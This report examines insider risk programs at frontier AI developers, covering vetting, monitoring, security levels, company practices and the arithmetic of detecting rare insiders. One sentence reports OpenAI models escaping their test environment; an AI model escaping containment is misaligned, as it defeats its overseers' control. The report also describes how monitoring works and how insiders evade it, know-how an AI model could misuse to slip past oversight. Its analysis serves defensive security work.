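# Insider risk programs at frontier AI developers and their limits

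## What an insider is and what an insider risk program does

An insider risk program is the staff, rules and tools an organization uses to vet, limit, watch and investigate people it has given inside access. Governments built these programs, which they call insider threat programs, to protect classified information. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now run them too, to keep staff from leaking information, stealing models or damaging the work. Most of the evidence on how well these programs work comes from governments and other industries.

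### Who counts as an insider

The word "insider" has two meanings in the literature. A 2012 US government policy, included in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to a government resource, whether people, buildings, information, equipment or networks. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adds people who had access in the past. Under both definitions, every employee is an insider, and so is a repair person with a badge. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, instead use the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's personnel security authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it adopted one under which, Martin and Mercer remark, literally everyone is an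 insider.

Defining an insider by access is more useful, because a security team has to make decisions about people before anyone knows which of them will do harm. A software agent with its own credentials is also an insider under this definition.

Insider risk is the possibility that anyone with access causes harm, by accident or on purpose. An insider threat is a particular person who intends harm or is already doing it. Official usage is looser. The 2012 policy's definition of insider threat includes harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers both a spy and a clerk who misaddresses an email. An organization can reduce insider risk by changing what everyone can access, without suspecting anyone, but to deal with an insider threat it has to single out a person, and it may pick the wrong one.

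CISA divides careless insiders into the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them (for example, by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door), and people who make a mistake. Disgruntled insiders want revenge, often for being dismissed or for not getting a promotion or bonus they expected.

Other insiders act for an outsider who has paid, persuaded or threatened them. The US research organization RAND (2024) studied how attackers could steal AI models and pointed out that recruiters need not reveal who they are or what they want. A spy can pose as a campaigner for openness or for slower AI progress, whichever suits the target. Recruiters can also create their own leverage by talking someone into copying one harmless-looking file, then threatening to report them unless they continue.

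An infiltrator already has hostile intent when joining, and may use a false name. Martin and Mercer consider this less common; in most known cases, the person turned only after joining. But known cases are a skewed sample because the best-hidden insiders are never discovered.

Some employees disclose information out of conscience. US law may protect an employee who takes evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator but not one who posts internal plans online. To a security team watching the network, the copying that precedes either disclosure can look the same as theft. An insider can also fit more than one category. A sincere objector may be working for a foreign state without knowing it if a recruiter has posed as an ally in a good cause.

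### What an AI developer stands to lose

Three harms matter most at an AI developer. The mildest is usually a leak, which is an unauthorized disclosure of confidential information, whatever the motive. The damage depends on the content. A leaked launch date spoils some publicity, but rivals can use a leaked research plan to decide which ideas to pursue.

The most studied harm is theft, especially of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, whose cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). In the talk *Security*,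 Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting AI data centers, adds that thieves can remove the safety training and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The developer also cannot recover leaked weights, and by 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked.

Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code, results and plans that would help a rival build a similar model. They are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a monitoring system can catch the large transfer needed to move them. But an engineer can memorize the architecture, as RAND notes, and Thiergart says a valuable algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code.

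Sabotage is deliberate damage to models, data, code or research by someone with access. Thiergart worries most about covert sabotage that takes effect gradually while AI systems do much of the research on their successors and each advance speeds up the next. A developer that lost days, weeks or months at that point might never catch up with a close rival. She grants that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to do this, and the argument assumes a close race. Sabotage can also do more ordinary harm that doesn't depend on a race. A quietly corrupted training run wastes what the company spent on it, and staff then have to doubt every result they drew from it.

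### How a program works, step by step

The fullest public description of a working program is the *Insider Threat Guide* (2017), which the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) wrote for US government agencies. Companies do less, but they follow much the same order: vetting, limiting access, logging, flagging, triage, investigation and response. An invented research engineer, Ruth Pell, will illustrate these steps. She has applied for a job working on an AI developer's training code.

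An insider risk program begins with vetting. Human resources and security staff confirm a candidate's identity, right to work and employment history, and may look for a criminal record or heavy debts. They can wrongly reject someone over an old, irrelevant debt, or approve someone who turns against the company three years later, because no pre-employment check can detect a grievance that does not yet exist. Personality tests add little, since according to Martin and Mercer, traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk.

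Her manager then decides what she needs to access, and security staff grant it. For three weeks she helps debug a large model and has permission to read its weights. The project ends, but nobody withdraws the permission. Security professionals call this privilege creep, and it often happens to honest employees. If her manager is too strict, she cannot do her job, or her colleagues start passing her files by unrecorded routes.

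From an employee's first day, software logs what she does on the company's systems. On classified government networks, the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) expects monitoring to capture keystrokes, screens, copies of files and the full content of email and chat. Company lawyers decide how much of this the employer may collect and what it must tell staff. Logging misses what happens outside the company's systems, such as someone photographing a screen with a private phone. It can also create a new danger, because the logs contain intimate material that someone has to guard. NITTF advises against telling even the IT staff who install the monitoring how it works in detail, because they have the widest access.

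Suppose an employee named Ruth copies four hundred files of training code at eleven one night to a storage area she has never used before, and a software rule flags the transfer. If the security team makes the rule too sensitive, it will flag hundreds of people like Ruth every week, but if the rule isn't sensitive enough, it will miss a patient thief who copies ten files a night. Colleagues and managers can raise flags too, and the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) wants each department to know in advance what it should report.

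An analyst triages the alert, deciding whether it is worth investigating. NITTF recommends a central "hub" that combines information from security, human resources and other offices, because separate facts may form a pattern that no single office could see. Human resources knows that Ruth had a disappointing review in the spring, which looks like a motive when combined with her late-night copying. Combining facts this way can help identify a real threat, but it can also make an innocent employee look suspicious, since many people get bad reviews and many work late. An analyst with too many alerts might make the opposite mistake and close Ruth's without reading it. NITTF warns that too much irrelevant data can hide important details.

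The analyst refers the case to investigators on the security team, who preserve the logs and speak to Ruth's manager, with a lawyer advising them. He had asked her to move the files because a server was about to close, but only in conversation, so no record of the request exists. If the investigators had gone to Ruth first, they might have frightened an innocent employee or warned a guilty one. If she had been collecting evidence for a regulator, the inquiry could have turned into retaliation, which is why NITTF wants written procedures that protect whistleblowers as well as the evidence.

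Ruth's manager and human resources, legal and security staff decide together how to respond. Their options range from doing nothing, to a warning or the loss of some access, to dismissal and a referral to the police. In Ruth's case they close the matter, withdraw the permission to read weights that she should have lost months earlier, and tell the people who write the rules about the false alarm. They can still harm her if a note about the inquiry stays in her file and affects her next review.

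Suppose instead that Ruth had accepted a job with a rival that week and wanted the code for herself. The logs would be identical. Only the conversation with her manager distinguishes the two cases, and a manager can be mistaken, protective of her, or away.

NITTF tells agencies to assure their staff that a program watches for anomalous behavior and does not monitor people. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the definition NITTF uses for monitoring on government networks, which is the capability to record "the actions and activities of an individual, at any time, on any device". The cycle as a whole also has little scientific support. Martin, who once headed Britain's authority for personnel security, and Mercer concede that many of the field's established practices have only a limited basis in evidence.

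### From classified networks to technology companies

The model dates from 2010, when Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. The White House formed a committee in response, and in October 2011 President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). The order told every agency with a classified computer network to appoint a senior official and set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the task force that became NITTF, and barred the programs from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

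Minimum standards followed in November 2012. NITTF counts 26 of them. Agencies had to monitor user activity on all classified networks, train cleared staff within 30 days of their arrival, and have them sign a statement acknowledging that the agency could use the recorded activity against them. Program staff gained access to personnel files, travel records, financial disclosures and polygraph reports. Many agencies were still working toward the minimum standards when NITTF released a more ambitious framework in 2018.

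Defense contractors came next. A 2016 change to the Pentagon's industrial security manual required those with cleared staff to run their own programs, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) still prescribes training for the officials in charge of them. The government only advised other private companies to adopt the model. CISA's *Insider Threat Programs for the Critical Manufacturing Sector Implementation Guide* (2019) adapted it for manufacturers, and a general guide followed in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the general guide's September 2026 revision, which adds material on remote work, the use of AI to deceive, and employees who leave on bad terms. Technology companies, including AI developers, have adopted parts of the model.

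AI developers cannot copy all of a government insider risk program. A private employer has no security clearance files or polygraph reports to consult. Thiergart argues that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that too many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments (projects whose information only named staff may see) would reduce productivity too much. Her figures on staff are informal estimates, but her objection to compartments does not depend on them because it concerns how researchers work.

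### RAND's security levels

AI developers and their critics often describe security using a scale that RAND proposed in 2024 after interviewing about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each of its five levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | What the level asks for against insiders |
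|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training and access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Logs of sensitive actions, but no defense against insiders as such |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | An insider threat program; few people with access to weights; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | An advanced insider threat program; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
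| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are |

RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND deliberately left them out of SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer at SL2 may therefore have sound passwords, encryption and outside testing but little to stop an employee who decides to take the weights. SL3 covers only disgruntled employees without great resources. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service counts as part of that service's operation, which falls under SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

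The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger but disagreed about the remedy. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests letting researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so that few of the many people who work with a model can steal it.

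The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND excluded the protection of source code and training data, and the prevention of tampering, so a developer could fully meet SL3 and still lose its training methods to a departing engineer. Even for weights, outsiders have little evidence of where a company falls on the scale. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some much further behind, and added that none of this was public.

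## What frontier AI developers do about insiders

Frontier AI developers publish little about how they vet and watch their staff. As of late 2026, public information comes from job advertisements, safety policies, a securities filing and news reports, many of which rely on anonymous sources. The record is fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not show how many insiders either company has caught or how many innocent employees either has investigated.

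### OpenAI

OpenAI divides its most sensitive work into compartments, a practice the press reports as "tenting". According to a Financial Times account summarized in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025), the company restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products. While it was developing o1, a model it released in 2024, only staff with explicit clearance for that project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. This rule covers conversations that logging software cannot record, but it works only if employees follow it.

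The same account listed fingerprint readers on some rooms, offline computers for proprietary technology, and a network that blocks outside connections unless someone has approved them. It linked these measures to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accuses of copying its models by distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers. But any customer can collect a model's answers, so neither fingerprint readers nor tents would stop distillation. Gülen suspected that OpenAI was also worried about its own staff, because rivals were recruiting them and remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, kept leaking.

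*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), published in the Financial Times in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025, and the company has also hired from the CIA. The newspaper's source for the plans was a person familiar with them. OpenAI said in general terms that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously.

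Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that OpenAI for years stored most of its code in a single repository, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Anyone with access to the code could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the chat service Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

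OpenAI disputes how much this exposed. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository holds neither all its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The remaining disagreement is over what counts as critical. A research secret can be as short as a few lines of code, and an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI has moved all such secrets out of the main repository.

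The clearest public description of how OpenAI investigates its staff is a job advertisement. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes the company's search for a senior global security investigator, who will run inquiries lasting months, piece together evidence from logs, access records, digital forensics and interviews, and work with human resources, lawyers, IT staff and, if necessary, the police. Candidates need eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with behavior analytics, software that flags activity unusual for a given user or for that user's colleagues. The post pays $230,400 to $500,000 a year before shares and bonus. In early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for an insider risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000. These advertisements describe the work OpenAI wants done but don't show how well its current team does it.

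In February 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's security staff had used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Given a published article and the company's files, a language model could find documents that contain the same facts, and investigators could then list who had opened them. That list would not be enough to identify the leaker. If eighty people opened a document and one of them leaked it, the other seventy-nine are innocent, and the leaker might not be on the list at all if they heard the information in conversation. Tenting makes such a search easier, since a document that only six people can open yields at most six names.

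### The dispute over speed at OpenAI

The five people who spoke to Reuters said OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in general "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

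Two employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate, months before OpenAI models escaped from their test environment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. This supports the charge better than DePue's remark because it includes the executives' reason.

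In response to the Reuters report, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defenses against insiders, criminals and states. She said recent events show its program "identifying risks and responding decisively". The month before, OpenAI had announced that it had found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room. That discovery shows the program can catch something, but it doesn't show how much the program misses or answer a complaint about what management did in 2022. Widmann and the former employees could both be right if OpenAI neglected security for years and then changed course.

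There is some evidence of such a change. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. On November 2, OpenAI announced that 25% of its product engineers had joined its last "security sprint", a short push to find and fix weaknesses (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). The two accounts probably describe the same event, but a reassignment may last, while engineers return to their old work when a sprint ends. It is also unclear how much of the work concerned insiders, since fixing weaknesses that outside hackers could use does little about an engineer who already has a password.

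Tighter security also has drawbacks for a company in a race. Reuters' sources said that extra controls take up engineers' time, slow the work and could complicate plans to go public. Open research practices help OpenAI and Anthropic recruit. An executive who put off a security measure may have made a poor decision after weighing these drawbacks, or may not have considered them at all.

### Anthropic

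Anthropic told the Financial Times, without giving details, that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper reported that the company had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. According to Anthropic's advertisement for an insider risk investigator, which Huxiu also describes, the investigator handles technical alerts, runs each case from start to finish and conducts sensitive interviews with employees. The investigator also works out whether outsiders are trying to recruit or pressure staff, so an employee may come to the team's attention as a target before doing anything wrong. Anthropic expects its investigators to use Claude to speed up the work, as OpenAI does with its own AI.

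In the filing it made with US regulators before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic also wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It added that states and competitors could pressure people after they join. The statement about false identities deserves more weight than most warnings in such filings because it reports something that has already happened. Most of the warnings deserve little weight because companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic did not say how many applicants it meant, who sent them, or whether any got a job.

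Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous models, has been unusually specific about which insiders it covers. Version 2.2, in force at the end of 2025, is one of twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. For models above certain danger thresholds, the policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard, under which Anthropic committed to protecting model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, but the standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders or any insider working for a state.

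The policy distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider had no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider had lasting access or could request temporary access. Ruth Pell, the invented engineer who received permission to read weights for three weeks, would have counted as sophisticated, and so would a colleague who had only the right to request that permission. The standard therefore covered theft of the weights by employees who would first have to break into the systems that hold them, but not by employees who had access or could request it.

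One defense of this choice is that few people should have such access and a company has its own commercial reasons to choose them carefully, so a public promise about them may add little. A company can also watch a group that its standard leaves out. But RAND's SL3, which limits who can reach the weights, concentrates on the group that Anthropic left out, so a company could have met the insider clause of ASL-3 and still fallen short of SL3.

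Some of Anthropic's later measures do constrain people who can log in. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis of security at frontier companies, points to two controls in the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved, so an employee cannot install a copying tool. The other limits how fast data can leave the network, which helps protect large files such as model weights but not a secret that fits on a page. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, giving an analyst time to notice even if the thief has every permission.

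The same analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 as a group, without assessing each one. That is a step above Thiergart's guess for most of them in May 2025. The analysis counts allowlisting as an SL4 measure but notes that SL4 requires enforcement in hardware, while Anthropic enforces its data limit in the network. An insider with administrator rights would find hardware enforcement harder to switch off.

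### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other leading developers. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, contain measures to secure model weights. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so these promises have some legal force. But a promise to secure weights does not describe an insider risk program. A company can keep it by denying nearly everyone access to the weights, by closely monitoring the people who use them, or both, and these approaches would affect employees very differently.

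Meta has gone furthest in restricting physical access, if the Financial Times is right that its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park, California, that other staff cannot enter. Constantin notes that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This protects against curious colleagues from other departments, but not against anyone who works inside. Little is known about how Google DeepMind and xAI vet recruits, monitor staff or handle alerts.

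### Hiring for counterintelligence

Hiring is another measure of how seriously the companies take insider risk. The workforce data company Revelio Labs counts jobs in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies. It counted nine for Anthropic in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. For OpenAI, it counted nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026.

It is unclear whether Revelio counted hires or vacancies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, takes the figures from a Reuters compilation and writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees", while Huxiu uses a Chinese word for recruitment that could also cover vacancies. Ma's reading is likelier, since he also writes that the chip maker Nvidia "actually hired 16 people" for such work this year. The difference matters because a vacancy can stay open for months, and Christopher Falkenberg,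 a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply.

Even as counts of hires, the figures are less informative about insiders than they seem. Reuters' examples of counterintelligence jobs include Anthropic's opening for a threat-intelligence engineer, who watches outsiders by tracking foreign hacking groups and writing rules to detect them. Both companies have also grown quickly, which may explain part of the rise. The figures do show that the teams are new. If Revelio's count is right, most of the people Anthropic hired for this work since the start of 2024 arrived in 2026, and they are learning what normal behavior looks like in a company that keeps changing.

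### Vendors and contractors

A developer's monitoring covers its own systems, but much of its confidential information is stored on other companies' systems. Cathedral, a security firm in Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities, demonstrated this by attacking the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. Huxiu reports that Cathedral's AI agent took less than twelve hours to reach meeting notes, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test touched a limited set of systems and no weights or code. A spy would still value the salaries and job offers, which show who is underpaid and might be open to recruitment.

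Contractors have caused a real breach as well as a simulated one. In April 2026 an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. That contractor counts as an insider if insiders are defined by access. Anthropic's policy did not make clear whether the staff of cloud companies whose data centers run its models were insiders too. Anthropic had promised to stop teams of corporate spies, but its ASL-3 standard excluded insiders with access to the weights, so it was unclear whether the promise covered a team of spies who had that access through their jobs at a cloud company.

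Testing security can also create new insiders. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI said Cathedral's researchers would join its next sprint and use OpenAI's models alongside its own teams to challenge its defenses. These researchers may well find weaknesses that employees have missed, but while they work there, OpenAI has to decide what they can see and check what they do with it.

### Executives

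Insider risk programs at AI developers depend at every step on people whom the chief executive can overrule. They may therefore fail to detect or stop a chief executive who is compromised.

A founder never goes through vetting as a job applicant. Nobody in the company can easily refuse a chief executive's request for information, and a romance leaves no trace in the company's logs. If an analyst became suspicious, the case would go to managers, lawyers and human resources staff who all ultimately report to the person under suspicion. Huxiu quotes a security recruiter as saying that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. Nvidia spent nearly $4 million on Huang's physical security in its 2026 financial year, but bodyguards do not vet the people their employer chooses to see. A former head of security at ASML, which makes chip-making machines, estimated from long experience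 rather than survey data that 90% of companies ignore the risk to executives.

Executives are also hard to warn. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer speaks up, the executive may be too attached to the person to listen. O'Neill recommends teaching executives to recognize manipulation and giving other people a way to intervene when the boss ignores them. The second measure matters more, because training helps only executives who are willing to apply it to someone they trust.

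US intelligence agencies, which could see things that Nvidia could not, raised the alarm in Huang's case. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives complain the help is often one-sided. Even a prompt warning about a chief executive has to reach the board, which has the power to act on it. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. It is unclear whether a security officer at OpenAI, or at any other frontier developer, could take such a warning to the board without going through the chief executive.

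## Why rare insiders are hard to detect

A frontier AI developer may employ thousands of people, of whom a handful at most would steal its models or sabotage its work. If it tests all of them, whether with software, a polygraph or a manager's judgment, most of the people it flags will be innocent unless the test almost never flags an innocent person. A better security team would face the same problem, because innocent employees would still far outnumber the others.

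### Detection, deterrence, prevention and attribution

Detection means noticing that a particular insider is doing harm, or preparing to, while there is still time to act. Deterrence means someone who could do harm decides against it for fear of getting caught. It can work even when monitoring is poor, as long as staff believe the monitoring works. Prevention means making the harmful act harder, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its network slows a thief nobody suspects. Attribution means working out who caused a known harm. OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to look for leakers was attribution, since the press had already published the leaked material.

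A company that traces a known leak to one employee has shown that it can attribute leaks, but this is weak evidence that it can detect them. A company with no known thefts may have deterred them, prevented them, missed them or never faced any. Detection needs more accurate tests than attribution, deterrence or prevention, because the security team has to pick out a person without knowing that anything has happened.

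### The arithmetic of rare events

The value of a flag depends on the test's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are harmful insiders. Three numbers determine it. The base rate, b, is the share of staff who are harmful insiders. The sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful insiders whom the test flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent staff whom the test flags.

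In a company of N people, b × N are harmful and the test flags s × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are innocent, and the test flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are harmful insiders, and uses a test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the test flags 4.5 of the five harmful insiders and about 50 of the 4,995 innocent staff, so about 8% of the people it flags are harmful insiders.

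The test is still useful. An analyst who picked employees at random would be right 0.1% of the time, so the test improves the odds about eightyfold. If checking a flag against a log takes ten minutes, the dozen checks needed to find each real insider take only two hours. But if every flag leads to suspension, the company suspends eleven innocent people for each guilty one.

A test sensitive enough to catch all five insiders would raise the positive predictive value only to 9%. Reducing false positives helps much more, but the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of all flags to be right.

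The figure of five insiders is an assumption, and it may be too high. No AI developer is known to have published a base rate, and any count would leave out insiders nobody caught. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) noted that one major spy had been caught in the FBI, among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. If the 5,000 staff included one harmful insider instead of five, about 2% of the people flagged by the same test would be harmful insiders.

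Monitoring software also repeats the test every day. Suppose it wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent staff on any given day, a tenth of the rate in the example above. Over 250 working days, 5,000 people would still produce about 1,250 false alarms, or five a day. One or two analysts could read that many, but even if the software flags each of the five insiders once during the year, only about one alert in 250 concerns a real one. An analyst who has closed 250 innocent cases may well close a real one too. The false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on people with odd hours or unusual jobs. If they fell at random instead, about 22% of innocent staff would get at least one in a year.

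The usual remedy is to check the flagged people again. Suppose the security team retests everyone flagged by the original test, using a follow-up test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. If the two tests' errors are independent, about four insiders and 2.5 innocent people remain flagged, so 62% of those still flagged are insiders. But the team now misses about one insider in five instead of one in ten.

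| Group | Harmful insiders | Innocent people | Share who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the original test | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Still flagged after an independent follow-up | 4.05 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Still flagged after a follow-up that wrongly confirms half the innocent | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |

Two tests are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can set off both. Ruth Pell, the invented engineer, copied four hundred files late at night because a server was about to close. A test for unusual copying would flag her, and so would a test for unusual hours. If the follow-up test wrongly confirms half of the innocent people flagged by the first, only 14% of the final flags are correct. A follow-up helps most when it uses different information. A conversation with Ruth's manager cleared her, while a second program checking the same logs would probably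 have flagged her again.

### What the polygraph showed

US agencies have faced this problem for decades with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The National Research Council illustrated it with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners set the threshold to catch most spies, eight spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. Setting it to protect loyal employees reduces their failures to 39, but eight of the ten spies then pass.

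The Council calculated these figures from an assumed accuracy index of 0.90 rather than measuring them in an experiment. At that accuracy, a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council's evidence on real accuracy came from 57 studies, typically of mock crimes, and it concluded that these studies almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in the field. Real screening would therefore do worse than calculated.

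The National Research Council also found that the base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or threshold. It compared two uses of the same polygraph test, which catches half of all liars. If half of the criminal suspects tested are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive. If one in 1,000 employees tested is a serious threat, the chance for an employee who fails is 0.4%. An investigator who has seen the polygraph work well in criminal cases may therefore badly overrate it for screening staff.

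Passing a polygraph is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for 15 years. The Council judged that if the bureau had tested him three times in that period, he would probably have done considerable damage before any test caught him. Yet it found that counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing the polygraph clears a person of suspicion. An agency that believes this may relax its other defenses and end up less secure than it would have been without the test.

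The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories do nuclear weapons work, later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number who fail wrongly, but each failure is more credible only if spies are more common among those still tested. That is plausible when those employees hold the most valuable secrets, since recruiters will target them, but the size of the effect is unknown. An AI developer that watched only the staff who can read its model weights would rely on the same assumption.

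### Behavior analytics on real activity

The most relevant published test of behavior analytics (software that flags unusual activity) comes from Google, which owns Google DeepMind, though it concerns Google's staff as a whole. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Google has used since 2018.

Facade scores single events, such as an employee opening a document. One neural network turns facts about the employee, including role, team, meetings and code reviews, into a list of numbers. Another network does the same for the document, using the people who have opened it before. The further apart the two lists are, the more unusual the event. Google had too few real insiders to learn from, so its engineers trained the networks on ordinary activity and on artificial examples made by pairing employees with documents at random.

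To test a system for detecting malicious insiders, 15 Google employees played the part and used their normal access to look for sensitive information. Investigators matched about 1,000 events to the exercise, out of roughly ten billion recorded a year. Finding most of the simulated attacks by reviewing single events would have meant auditing thousands of events a day, which was too much work. Google's researchers instead ranked people by their activity over the past seven days. Analysts who audited the ten highest-ranked people every day would have caught three or four of the 15 simulated attackers.

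Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of Google's workforce of more than 100,000, so the false positive rate is remarkably low. Keeping it that low meant missing roughly three-quarters of the attackers. At the same rates, a developer with 5,000 staff and five harmful insiders would have about 125 false alarms a year and catch one insider. The comparison is rough, since a smaller company has less data to learn from. The evaluation overstates detection in one respect, because it assumes that analysts recognize every attacker they audit. It may also understate the benefit, since catching one member of a group can expose the others. Kantchelian and colleagues report that within weeks of its introduction, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected.

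Facade looks for access that a person's job does not explain, so it is unsuitable for catching employees who misuse files from their own work. Google relies on other defenses for that. This is a large gap for an AI developer whose most valuable secrets are in its researchers' daily work. Facade also does not cover AI agents, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, and Google's researchers say that how best to describe an agent is an open question.

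An earlier trial kept the people who built the detectors apart from those who designed the attacks. The Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, collected the computer activity of about 5,500 people at an unnamed business. Each month an outside team inserted made-up malicious activity, modeled on real cases, into the records of a few users. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports 484 experiments on two months of this data, with 13 inserted insiders in September and six in October.

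The paper's main result was an AUC of up to 0.979. AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious case above a random innocent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.979 means that, on average, about 2% of innocent cases rank above a malicious one. Each case was a user-day, meaning one person's activity on one day. A month held more than 100,000 user-days, so on average over 2,000 innocent ones would rank above a malicious one.

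The detector that scored 0.979 in October ranked two of the 44 malicious user-days in its top 50 and 37 in its top 5,000. An analyst who read only the top 50 would have missed 42 malicious user-days, and finding 37 of the 44 would have meant reviewing almost 5,000 innocent ones as well. The short list still has some value, because a single hit may be enough to start an investigation that finds the rest.

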